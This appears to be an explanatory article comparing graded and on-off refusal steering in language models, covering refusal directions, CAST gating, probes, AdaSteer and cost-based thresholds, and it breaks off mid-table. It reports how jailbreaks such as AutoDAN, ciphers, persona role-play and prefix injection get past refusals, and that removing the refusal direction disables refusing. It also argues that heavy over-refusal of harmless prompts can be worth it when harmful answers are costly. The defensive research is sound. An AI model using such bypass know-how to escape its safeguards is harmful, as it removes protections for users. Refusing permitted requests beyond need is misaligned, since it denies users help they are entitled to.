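# Setting refusal-steering strength from a probe score: graded strength compared with an on-off switch

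## How refusal steering works and why its strength must be chosen

Refusal steering is a way to make a language model decline harmful requests by changing the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, without further training. Developers already train chat models to refuse such requests, but jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request or argue the model out of refusing it, often still get an answer. Steering shifts the model's internal numbers toward the values they usually have before a refusal.

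Whoever applies the push has to choose its size. If the push is too small, the jailbreak still works, and if it is too large, the model refuses ordinary questions or, at the extreme, produces gibberish. Some designs use one fixed size and switch the push on only for suspicious prompts, while others vary the size continuously with how suspicious the prompt looks. The two approaches differ most on the prompts that are hardest to judge.

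### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses a token's vector and those of the tokens before it to compute an update, then adds that update to the token's vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model often used in this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

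After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token. The end of the prompt is therefore a natural place to read activations, because by then the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply. Chat models surround each request with formatting tokens, so "the end" can mean any of several positions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) take activations from the token just before the reply, which they treat as the model's decision state. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last prompt token for one model and the fifth from the end for another.

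To find which way refusal lies, researchers run two sets of prompts through the model, average the activations of each set, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

Here $R$ is a set of refused prompts, $N$ a set of answered ones, and $h(x)$ the activation for prompt $x$ at the chosen layer and token. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual prompts and leaves what differs between the sets. This difference in means can be estimated from little data. Joad and colleagues compared directions from 32 prompts per set with a direction from almost 20,000 prompts and found an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle).

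The choice of prompts matters more than their number. Subtracting activations for answered prompts from those for refused prompts gives a refusal direction, which tracks what the model does. Subtracting activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful prompts, when the model answers both, gives a harmfulness direction, because only the content differs. Many published "refusal directions" mix the two by contrasting refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, so two papers can use the same name for rather different vectors. In the data of Joad and colleagues, the mixed direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 with the direction from refused and answered harmful prompts.

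In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction was enough to control refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later work, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), finds that refusal spreads over several dimensions and that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A single direction is still a fair simplification for choosing steering strength, though. Joad and colleagues extracted 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and found that steering along any of them raised refusals in much the same way. The choice of direction mostly affected how the refusal was worded.

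### Adding the vector

Steering itself is one addition:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The vector $v$ points along the refusal direction, and the coefficient $\lambda$ is the steering strength. Later layers compute on the shifted activation, so the final probabilities move toward tokens that open a refusal, such as "Sorry". The model conditions each token on those before it, so a reply that starts as a refusal tends to continue as one.

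Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Refused prompts average (4, 3) and answered prompts average (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is (0.6, 0.8). Now take a new prompt with activation (3, −1). Its projection onto the direction, counting from the answered average, is

$$(3-1)\times 0.6 + (-1+1)\times 0.8 = 1.2$$

On this scale the average answered prompt sits at 0 and the average refused prompt at 5, so the model will probably answer this prompt, which sits at 1.2. Steering with strength 2 moves the activation to (4.2, 0.6) and its position to 3.2. Because the steering vector has unit length, the position always changes by exactly the strength. If the model switches from answering this prompt to refusing it at position 3, the required strength is 1.8. A prompt that started at −1 and switched at the same position would need a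 strength of 4.

A steering strength is meaningful only for the model, vector and place of application it was chosen for. With unit vectors, Joad and colleagues report results at strength 100 for Gemma-2-9B, 15 for Qwen-7B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) leaves its vector at its original length, adds it at every layer, and needs a strength of only about 0.1 to 0.2 for most jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B. Strength also has an upper limit, above which the generated text becomes incoherent. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tries several values on held-out prompts and chooses one below that limit.

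### Borderline prompts and the tests for them

Over-refusal is usually defined as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer exists, and *OR-Bench* (2024) adopts this definition. It happens mostly on borderline prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. A standard example is a shop owner asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. Many jailbreaks work by making a harmful request resemble a harmless one.

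For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a safe prompt can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others have a harmless target or a fictional setting. They added 200 unsafe prompts by changing safe ones just enough to make them harmful, such as replacing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Llama 2, using the system prompt it shipped with, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.

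Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced OKTest in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*. They listed over a thousand sensitive words, had GPT-4 write safe questions containing them, and checked the results by hand, keeping 300 test questions and 50 spare ones. They also traced how much a word like "kill" influenced a model's judgment of whether a sentence was safe, and found the influence about as strong in harmless sentences as in harmful ones. If a steering scheme takes its harmfulness score from the same activations, that score may also respond to the word regardless of context.

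OR-Bench generates its prompts automatically and in far larger numbers, and it is much harder. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives these refusal rates for two unsteered models:

| Model | XSTest, safe prompts | OKTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.2% | 25.3% | 67.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.6% | 27.3% | 78.7% |

A steering method that adds few wrong refusals on XSTest could still add many on prompts like those in OR-Bench. All three tests focus on harmless prompts that look harmful. To test harmful prompts that look harmless, researchers use collections of jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues test seven kinds, including ciphers, low-resource languages and requests hidden in code or LaTeX tables.

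Three rates recur in the results. The defence success rate is the share of attacks that the model refuses, and the attack success rate is the share that get a harmful answer. These two may not add up to 100% because Zhao and colleagues use GPT-4o to check whether a reply explicitly rejects the question, whereas Bosco and Srinivasan use a safety classifier to check whether it is unsafe. A garbled reply would probably count as neither a successful defence nor a successful attack. The compliance rate is the share of harmless prompts that get a full answer. It follows the XSTest categories of full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and a reply that first refuses and then helps doesn't count.

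Small differences between papers' results mean little. Zhao and colleagues report 89.3% full compliance on XSTest for unsteered Gemma-2-9B, but the 17.6% refusal rate in the table above allows at most 82.4% full compliance for what should be the same model and prompts.

### What one constant strength does

The simplest policy is to add the same vector at the same strength to every prompt. Joad and colleagues swept the strength on Gemma-2-9B, using a direction from ordinary safety refusals and 200 test prompts, half of them harmful:

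| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

The rows can only be compared with each other, because the paper gives 50% in both columns for the unsteered model, which doesn't fit with 25% over-refusal at strength 10. Raising the strength from 10 to 30 increases refusals of harmful prompts by two points and refusals of harmless ones by 34. The lowest strength tested that refuses every harmful prompt also refuses nearly every harmless one.

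Joad and colleagues' stated rule is to use the smallest constant strength at which the model refuses at least 90% of harmful prompts while over-refusal stays under a chosen limit. Any limit above 25% would give a strength of 10 here. Their main results nevertheless use 100, which helps show that all the directions saturate but is useless as a setting for a deployed model.

Jailbreaks make the problem worse because they differ so much. Zhao and colleagues tested Jailbreak Antidote, an earlier method with a fixed strength, on Llama-3.1-8B. The defence success rate rose from 30% to 100% against AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and from 0% to 61% against ciphers, but fell from 67% to 44% against requests in low-resource languages. Compliance on OKTest also dropped, from 92.8% to 87.2%. Zhao and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned Jailbreak Antidote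 badly, but they also varied its settings and found that stronger defence lowered compliance. Adjusting a fixed strength can only trade defence against compliance, because the same strength applies to a disguised attack and to a question about Python.

### From a score to a strength

To treat prompts differently, a scheme needs a score, some number that it reads from each prompt's activations before it steers. The projection in the example above is one such score. Another comes from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels, such as harmful and harmless. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

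$$z = w \cdot h + b$$

The result $z$ is the raw score, which can take any value. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A raw score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5. For example, a harmfulness probe with weights (1, −0.4) and constant −1.2 gives the prompt at (3, −1) a raw score of 3 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 2.2, which becomes a probability of 0.90. Yet the same prompt was only 1.2 out of 5 on the way to refusal. In a successful jailbreak, the model can answer even though the activation contains clear evidence of harm.

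Probes of this kind can be very good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Bosco and Srinivasan report an AUROC of 0.99 on harmful and harmless prompts that they had matched for wording. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. A probe restricted to surface features scored 0.54, close to guessing. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value doesn't show that the probe is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten prompts with a score of 0.90 really are harmful. A probe that classifies well may also give a poor steering vector. Amplifying the probe's direction failed to control refusal, so Bosco and Srinivasan use the probe to detect harm and steer along a difference in means.

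A rule must then convert the score into a strength. With a maximum strength of 10, the main shapes are:

- constant: $\lambda = 10$, whatever the score
- step: $\lambda = 10$ if $p > 0.5$, otherwise 0
- ramp: $\lambda = 10p$, or its smoother relative the S-curve, $\lambda = 10/(1 + e^{-10(p - 0.5)})$

Applied to three invented prompts, they give:

| Prompt | Raw score | Probability | Constant | Step | Ramp | S-curve |
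|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmless | −2.2 | 0.10 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Borderline | −0.2 | 0.45 | 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Plainly harmful | 2.2 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 | 9.0 | 9.8 |

The step is on-off gating, which conditional activation steering (CAST) uses. The ramp and the S-curve are graded strength. AdaSteer also fits ramps, but to positions along two directions instead of a probability. The boundary between on-off and graded strength is not sharp, since replacing the 10 in the S-curve's exponent with 100 makes it almost a step. A ramp in the probability is also an S-curve in the raw score, because the probability is a sigmoid of that score.

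All three rules give the plainly harmful prompt nearly the same steering strength, but they differ on the borderline one. If a slight rewording raised the borderline prompt's probability from 0.45 to 0.55, the step would jump from 0 to 10, while the ramp would go from 4.5 to 5.5 and the S-curve from 3.8 to 6.2. Whether the gentler change affects the outcome depends on the strength at which the model starts refusing the prompt. If that strength is 5, the rewording flips the outcome under all three rules. If it is 8, only the step produces a refusal, and the graded rules change the activation but not the decision.

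## The case for one fixed strength behind a threshold

The argument for on-off gating starts from the premise that refusal is a yes-or-no outcome. Once steering is strong enough to make the model refuse, adjusting the strength more finely gains nothing, and the only difficulty is choosing which prompts to steer.

### How CAST works

The standard example is CAST, which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. CAST uses a condition vector $c$ to recognise harmful prompts and a separate refusal vector $v$ to produce refusals:

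$$h' = h + f(s)\,\lambda v, \qquad f(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta$ is the threshold, and the score $s$ is the cosine similarity between an activation and its own projection onto the condition vector:

$$s = \cos(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h), \qquad \mathrm{proj}_c h = \frac{c \cdot h}{c \cdot c}\, c$$

The score amounts to the length of the projection divided by the length of the activation. Take the activation (3, −1) again, with a condition vector of (0.8, −0.6). The projection is (2.4, −1.8), which has length 3, and the activation has length 3.16, so the score is 0.95. Doubling the activation to (6, −2) would leave the score at 0.95, because CAST measures direction and ignores length. (In practice Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a tanh function, to make the scores more predictable.)

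Setting CAST up takes four steps:

1. **Condition vector.** Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 kinds of harm, and paired each with a random harmless instruction from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. They averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens, centred the results, and took the direction along which they varied most (the first principal component).
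2. **Refusal vector.** They took 100 Alpaca instructions and attached 100 refusing or complying openings to each, such as "Sorry" or "Sure!". They then found the main direction of variation in the activations at the attached words. Both sides of the contrast contain the same harmless instructions, so this direction reflects refusing and not harm.
3. **Condition search.** A program tries combinations of layer, threshold and direction of the inequality, because harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones at some layers and lower at others. It keeps the combination with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is $2T/(2T + F + M)$, where $T$ counts harmful prompts that the rule flags, $F$ harmless prompts that it flags, and $M$ harmful prompts that it misses.
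4. **Strength.** Lee and colleagues chose the strength and the layers for the refusal vector by hand.

The model checks the condition once, while processing the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, the model adds the refusal vector at every token from then on. The settings differ widely between models. Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned Llama 3, flags a prompt when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048, then steers at strength 1.7 in layers 15 and 17 to 24. Zephyr flags a prompt when the score at layer 2 is above 0.558.

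Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of each that the models refused without steering, with the refusal vector always on, and with the gate:

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Always on | Gated | Harmless: unsteered | Always on | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
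| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

The gate keeps most of the added refusals of harmful prompts and removes nearly all the added refusals of harmless ones. On six of the seven models, the refusal rate on harmless prompts is within 2.2 points of the unsteered rate. Later comparisons such as *PatchBench* (2026) also isolate the gate's effect by giving CAST the same refusal vector and strength as always-on steering.

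These prompts were easy to separate, though. One of the paper's examples of a harmless request is to name two countries that use the euro, which is clearly not an attack. The refusal count is also generous because it includes any reply containing a word such as "sorry", "illegal" or "harmful", even an answer that comes with a warning. Lee and colleagues chose a step for simplicity, not because they had found it better than a graded rule, and they noted that $f$ could take a more complex form.

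### A gate for Falcon-Mamba

Bosco and Srinivasan put a similar gate on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. Such a model updates a running summary of the text at each token, whereas a transformer accesses the earlier tokens directly.

Their score is the probability from a linear probe. They trained the probe on harmful and harmless prompts, both plain and wrapped in jailbreak templates, so that it could not succeed just by recognising a template. The probe fired on 78% of wrapped harmless prompts before they added such prompts to the training data, and on none afterwards. Both the probe and the refusal direction come from the update a layer computes, before the model adds it to the token's activation.

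The probe scores each prompt once. If the probability passes the threshold, the model adds the refusal direction at a fixed strength in several layers for the whole answer. Bosco and Srinivasan decided against checking every token because the tokens that follow a flagged prompt also tend to score as harmful and would keep triggering the steering.

They tested 200 harmful prompts under each of three jailbreaks:

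| Jailbreak | Attack success, unsteered | Attack success, gated | 95% interval, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection (dictates how the reply begins) | 98.0% | 5.0% | 2.7–9.0% |
| Persona role-play | 81.5% | 30.0% | 24.1–36.7% |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% | 12.0–22.3% |

The intervals account only for the limited number of prompts, and even their upper ends are far below the unsteered rates. Steering every prompt at the same strength gave the same three success rates, but the model then refused 86% of XSTest's safe prompts. With the gate it refused 12%, the same as without steering. That comparison makes the gate look better than it is, because the probe's training data included prompts of this kind. On a hard subset of OR-Bench, the probe flagged 21% of the harmless prompts, and refusals rose from 32.5% to 46.3%.

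A gate also gives no protection when its probe fails to fire. On RWKV-6, a recurrent model, the probe caught every harmful prompt without the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak and none with it. But Falcon-Mamba's probe still fired on all 100 attacked prompts when Bosco and Srinivasan optimised attacks against the defence, and attack success was 1%.

### Practical advantages of a switch

When the gate is off, steering adds nothing to the model's activations, so the reply is exactly the one it would have given anyway. With a ramp, even a plainly harmless prompt with a probability of 0.10 gets a small push. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a gate for this reason in *InferAligner*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately for finance, medicine and mathematics, and the resulting models answered many harmful requests. Their gate adds a steering vector from Llama-2-chat, a sibling model with safety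 training, when the projection onto a harmfulness direction, plus a constant, is above zero. Jailbreak success fell from 48.2% to 0.2% in finance, from 21.4% to 0 in medicine and from 42.2% to 0 in mathematics. Accuracy on the models' own subjects was unchanged to the last reported digit, at 92.9%, 42.7% and 39.0%. This is an easy test, however, because exam questions and financial headlines look nothing like harmful requests, so a gate would seldom open on them by mistake.

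*SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2025) shows that steering every prompt can lower general accuracy even when a threshold sets the direction. Cao, Yang and Zhao mainly wanted to reduce over-refusal, so their model adds the refusal vector for prompts classed as harmful and subtracts it for the rest. To score a prompt, they append an agreeable word such as "Sure", measure how the final activation shifts, and compare that with the average shift for known harmful prompts. Llama-2-7B-chat's refusals of XSTest's safe prompts fell from 58.0% to 9.2%, while its refusals of the unsafe prompts fell only from 100% to 93.5%. But its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 47.2% to 40.5%, though the 13B model lost less than a point. Bosco and Srinivasan's probe never fired on MMLU, so their gate could not change the score.

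A second advantage is that developers have only one strength to validate. Wang and colleagues settled on a strength of 4.0 after trying 40 harmful prompts and say that they put little effort into tuning it. Cao and colleagues varied both the strength and the threshold on Llama-2-7B-chat, and the strength mattered far less:

| Setting varied | Range | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused |
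|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 1.5 to 4.0 | 9.2–10.8% | 91.0–94.0% |
| Threshold | 0.80 to 0.60 | 3.6% rising to 65.2% | 71.0% rising to 100% |

The usable range was much narrower on Falcon-Mamba. In one of their sweeps, Bosco and Srinivasan found only one strength, 4, that both stopped the attacks and left the text coherent. These results suggest little benefit from a graded rule, since a wide range of strengths had nearly the same effect in the Llama-2 model and only one worked well in Falcon-Mamba.

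On-off gating is also easy to audit. A developer can run a test set twice, once without steering and once with the fixed strength on every prompt, and save both sets of replies. These give the results for every possible threshold, because a threshold only selects which of the two replies to use for each prompt. Changing the slope of a ramp changes the strength for almost every prompt, so the developer would have to generate the replies again. Conditions are also easy to combine. Lee and colleagues built rules such as "refuse if the prompt is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion", with a separate threshold for each condition. A developer who logs which conditions were met can explain every intervention.

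One objection to this simple design is that a developer with a good detector could skip the steering and return a standard refusal message. Bosco and Srinivasan tried this with the same probe. The message stopped the attacks as well as steering did and produced 47.5% refusals on the hard OR-Bench prompts, against 46.3% for steering. They therefore present their gate as evidence about where models represent refusal, not as a better defence. Wang and colleagues also describe a version with a fixed message but prefer steering because the model then explains why it is refusing. That explanation is a modest benefit to users.

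### Deriving the threshold from costs

None of these methods bases its threshold on how serious each kind of mistake is. CAST maximises F1, which counts a flagged harmless prompt and a missed harmful one equally. InferAligner's threshold lies halfway between the average harmful and average harmless training prompts, and Cao and colleagues chose the value that did best in their tests.

Decision theory offers a more principled way and the strongest argument for a step. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule that classifiers should choose the option with the lowest expected cost, even if it is probably the wrong one. For example, a bank may sensibly block a large card payment that is more likely legitimate than fraudulent.

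Elkan did not write about refusal, but the rule carries over directly. Suppose a prompt is harmful with probability $p$, answering a harmful prompt costs $c_{\text{harm}}$, refusing a harmless one costs $c_{\text{over}}$, and correct decisions cost nothing. Answering then has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{harm}}$, and refusing has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{over}}$. Refusing is cheaper when

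$$p\,c_{\text{harm}} > (1-p)\,c_{\text{over}}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c_{\text{over}}}{c_{\text{over}} + c_{\text{harm}}}$$

If a wrong refusal costs 1 and a harmful answer costs 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1:

| Probability of harm | Expected cost of answering | Expected cost of refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 | answer |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | tie |
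| 0.45 | 4.05 | 0.55 | refuse |
| 0.90 | 8.10 | 0.10 | refuse |

If answering a harmful prompt has a loss of 9 and refusing a harmless one has a loss of 1, the best policy is to refuse when the probability of harm is above 0.1 and answer when it is below, with no intermediate strength. A threshold of 0.5 would be right only if the two mistakes were equally bad. These losses also justify a good deal of over-refusal. Among 100 prompts with a 0.20 probability of harm, refusing them all turns away 80 harmless requests to stop 20 harmful ones, but the total loss is 80, compared with 180 for answering them all.

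A graded rule still requires choosing a threshold. Suppose every prompt needs a strength of 5 before the model refuses. The ramp $\lambda = 10p$ reaches 5 at a probability of 0.5, so it produces the same refusals as a switch that applies strength 5 from 0.5 upward. If wrongly answering a prompt is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing one, the threshold should be 0.1, and this ramp fails to refuse the prompts between 0.1 and 0.5. The steeper ramp $\lambda = 50p$ reaches 5 at 0.1, but a developer could more simply set the switch's threshold to 0.1. A ramp also steers some prompts too weakly to make the model refuse, which risks side effects for no benefit.

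*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) applies the same formula to a filter that blocks poisoned documents before a language model reads them. In 12 of the 26 test conditions, the cost-based threshold changed no decisions because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. The threshold matters only if some prompts get middling scores, as borderline prompts tend to.

The loss from a mistake can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the size of the payment. If answering a request for help with a weapon carried a loss of 99 instead of 9, the threshold for that request would be 0.01. Steering would still switch on at a single threshold for each kind of harm, and CAST's separate conditions could accommodate this.

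### When the step stops being the best rule

The formula needs a calibrated probability, and a probe's output may not be one. Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, while real traffic may contain one harmful prompt in a hundred. Elkan gives the correction, which is easiest to apply to odds. A probe output of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. Because the overall odds of harm fall from even in training to 1 to 99 in traffic, the correction divides the probe's odds by 99, giving a probability of about 0.083. With costs of 1 and 9, the model should now answer this prompt, and the gate should fire only when the probe's output is above about 0.92.

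On-off gating is less affected by poor calibration than a ramp, which uses the value of every score. If the probe ranks prompts correctly, a developer can find the right threshold by testing, as Elkan advises for classifiers whose probabilities are too extreme. But a threshold can fail badly when the inputs change. When Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned documents with shuffled words, their classifier still ranked documents well, with an AUROC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poisoned ones at its original threshold. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false alarms lowered the miss rate to 32.1%.

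The derivation also assumes that the gate can always produce a refusal, which requires one strength that is enough for every prompt. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It examines harmful prompts that models still answered under a method that adds a refusal direction when a classifier flags the prompt. For Gemma, the classifier had usually missed the prompt. For Qwen, the classifier had usually flagged it and the direction had been added, but the model still did not refuse. A better threshold would not help with prompts that were already flagged.

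Differences in required strength alone don't rule out an on-off switch. If stronger steering had no side effects, the switch could use the largest strength that any prompt needs. Side effects alone don't rule it out either. If every prompt needs a strength of 5, a weaker push does nothing useful and a stronger one does needless damage, so the only sensible choices are still 0 and 5. If steering at 5 adds a loss of 0.5, the threshold moves from 0.1 to 0.15, but the rule is still an on-off switch.

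The combination of the two is what can make graded strength better. Suppose half of all prompts need a strength of 3 and half need 8, and the score gives no clue as to which. Steering at 3 has side effects that cost 0.1, and steering at 8 has side effects that cost 1. With the same costs for mistakes, the expected totals are:

- no steering: $9p$
- strength 3: $0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(9p) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = 0.6 + 4p$
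- strength 8: $1 + (1-p) = 2 - p$

Strength 0 is best below a harm probability of 0.12, strength 3 from 0.12 to 0.28, and strength 8 above that. The best strength now rises with the score, because a higher chance of harm justifies more damage to the reply. The case for one fixed strength therefore depends on how much the required strength varies and how quickly side effects grow.

The last assumption is that the model either answers or refuses. Suppose it could also ask the user to clarify, with a loss of 0.5 whether or not the prompt is harmful. It should then answer below a probability of about 0.06, ask between 0.06 and 0.5, and refuse above 0.5. This rule still changes in steps, at two thresholds instead of one. A smooth rule would need a range of partly helpful replies, and steering does not reliably produce useful ones. Under role-play attacks on Falcon-Mamba, 169 of 200 steered replies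 opened with a refusal disclaimer, compared with 13 before steering, but 28 explicitly drifted from the disclaimer into giving the harmful help. Raising the strength suppressed the drift but made the text incoherent.

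## The case for fitting strength to what each prompt needs

AdaSteer estimates the strength each prompt needs instead of using one fixed strength. Zhao and colleagues raised the strength on individual prompts until the model changed its response, fitted lines relating the required strength to the prompt's position in activation space, and used those lines to set the strength for new prompts. AdaSteer has no gate, so every prompt gets some steering, which for harmless prompts can point away from refusal.

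### Two directions and two positions

AdaSteer builds its directions from average activations at the last prompt token. It needs averages for harmful prompts that the model refuses ($\mu_{\text{refused}}$), harmful prompts that it answers ($\mu_{\text{answered}}$), and harmless prompts that it answers ($\mu_{\text{harmless}}$). The rejection direction $d_R$ and the harmfulness direction $d_H$ are

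$$d_R = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}, \qquad d_H = \mu_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}$$

Unlike many published refusal directions, neither of these directions mixes refusal with harmfulness. The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench and look harmful, so the harmfulness direction is less likely to track alarming words alone. Despite its name, the harmfulness direction points from harmful to harmless, so a prompt further along it is safer.

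A prompt's two positions are its projections onto these directions, counted from the centre of the answered harmful prompts:

$$q_R = (h - \mu_{\text{answered}})\cdot d_R, \qquad q_H = (h - \mu_{\text{answered}})\cdot d_H$$

In the earlier two-number example, refused prompts averaged (4, 3) and answered prompts (1, −1). If all these prompts were harmful, the rejection direction would be (3, 4). The new prompt at (3, −1) would have a rejection position of 2 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 6, and the centre of the refused prompts would be at 25. These values are five times the earlier 1.2 and 5 because AdaSteer doesn't shrink the direction to unit length.

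AdaSteer then adds two vectors at every layer and token:

$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_r + \lambda_c v_c$$

The rejection vector $v_r$ is $d_R$. The compliance vector $v_c$ is meant to encourage an answer, and its strength $\lambda_c$ depends on the harmfulness position.

### The two laws

Under the "Rejection Law", prompts further in the negative direction along $d_R$ need a larger steering strength $\lambda_r$ before the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues plotted seven kinds of jailbreak and described the relation between position and required strength as almost linear.

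Simple geometry predicts a line. Suppose the model refuses whenever the rejection position passes some point $t$. Adding $\lambda_r d_R$ raises the position by $\lambda_r$ times the squared length of $d_R$, so the required strength is

$$\lambda_r = \frac{t - q_R}{\lVert d_R \rVert^2}$$

In the example, the squared length is 25. If refusal starts at position 15, the required strength is 0.6 − 0.04$q_R$. The prompt at 6 needs a strength of 0.36, and one at −5 needs 0.8. A real model might not follow this line, because AdaSteer steers many layers at once and different prompts may switch to refusal at different positions, so the relation needs experimental support. Zhao and colleagues first state it for kinds of jailbreak and then apply it to individual prompts, which is a stronger claim. They give no correlation or error for the fit.

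Under the "Harmfulness Law", safer prompts, those further along $d_H$, need a larger $\lambda_c$ to encourage an answer. This is odd if taken literally, since a safer prompt should need less help to get an answer. The main evidence is that harmless prompts score higher along $d_H$ than jailbreaks. That is a good reason to give harmless prompts more compliance steering, but it doesn't show how much they need.

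### From measurements to a clipped ramp

The fitting procedure has five steps:

1. Take harmful prompts that the model answers. Steer each one along the rejection direction at increasing strengths, and record its original position and the strength at which the model refuses.
2. Fit $\lambda_r = w_r q_R + b_r$ to these pairs.
3. Apply this rejection steering to harmless OR-Bench prompts. For each one that the model wrongly refuses, raise the compliance strength until the model answers, and record the harmfulness position and that strength. Fit $\lambda_c = w_c q_H + b_c$ to these pairs.
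4. Adjust both lines with a grid search on validation prompts, which include jailbreaks.
5. Set a lower and an upper limit on each strength.

Zhao and colleagues call the fitting "logistic regression", but the formula they print is a straight line. Logistic regression would pass that line through a sigmoid to give a probability, but here the output is a strength and there is no sigmoid. *PatchBench*, which reimplements the method, calls the two functions affine, meaning a slope times the position plus a constant. With the limits included, the rejection strength is

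$$\lambda_r = \min\bigl(u_r,\ \max(\ell_r,\ w_r q_R + b_r)\bigr)$$

where $\ell_r$ and $u_r$ are the lower and upper limits. This is a clipped ramp, flat at both ends and sloping in the middle. The compliance strength has the same form.

AdaSteer limits the steering strength because extreme values can make the model produce garbled text. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two small Qwen3 models' refusals of unsafe requests rose with the steering strength, peaked at about 0.3 to 0.5, and then fell to nearly zero. Without an upper limit, AdaSteer could steer so strongly on the most extreme jailbreaks that the model no longer refused them.

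### A worked example on Llama-3.1

For Llama-3.1-8B, AdaSteer calculates steering strength from the rejection position at layer 8, using a line with slope −0.02 and intercept −1.2, and keeps the result between 0.08 and 0.22. Ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a general test of helpfulness, have an average position of about −51. The line gives −0.02 × (−51) − 1.2 = −0.18, which the lower limit raises to 0.08. AutoDAN attacks average about −75, for which the line gives 0.30, and the upper limit cuts this to 0.22. The reported average strengths are 0.09 for AlpacaEval and 0.22 for AutoDAN. The AlpacaEval average is slightly above the minimum, presumably because some of the prompts have strengths between the two limits.

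The table gives the averages for all ten prompt sets. The jailbreak rows cover only attacks that the unsteered model answered. The last column is $\lambda_r - \lambda_c$, which would be the net push toward refusal if the compliance vector were the exact opposite of the rejection vector.

| Prompt set | Rejection position | $\lambda_r$ | Harmfulness position | $\lambda_c$ | $\lambda_r - \lambda_c$ |
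|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | −74.8 | 0.22 | −17.4 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Ciphers | −72.2 | 0.20 | −12.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AIM (amoral persona) | −71.8 | 0.21* | −17.5 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
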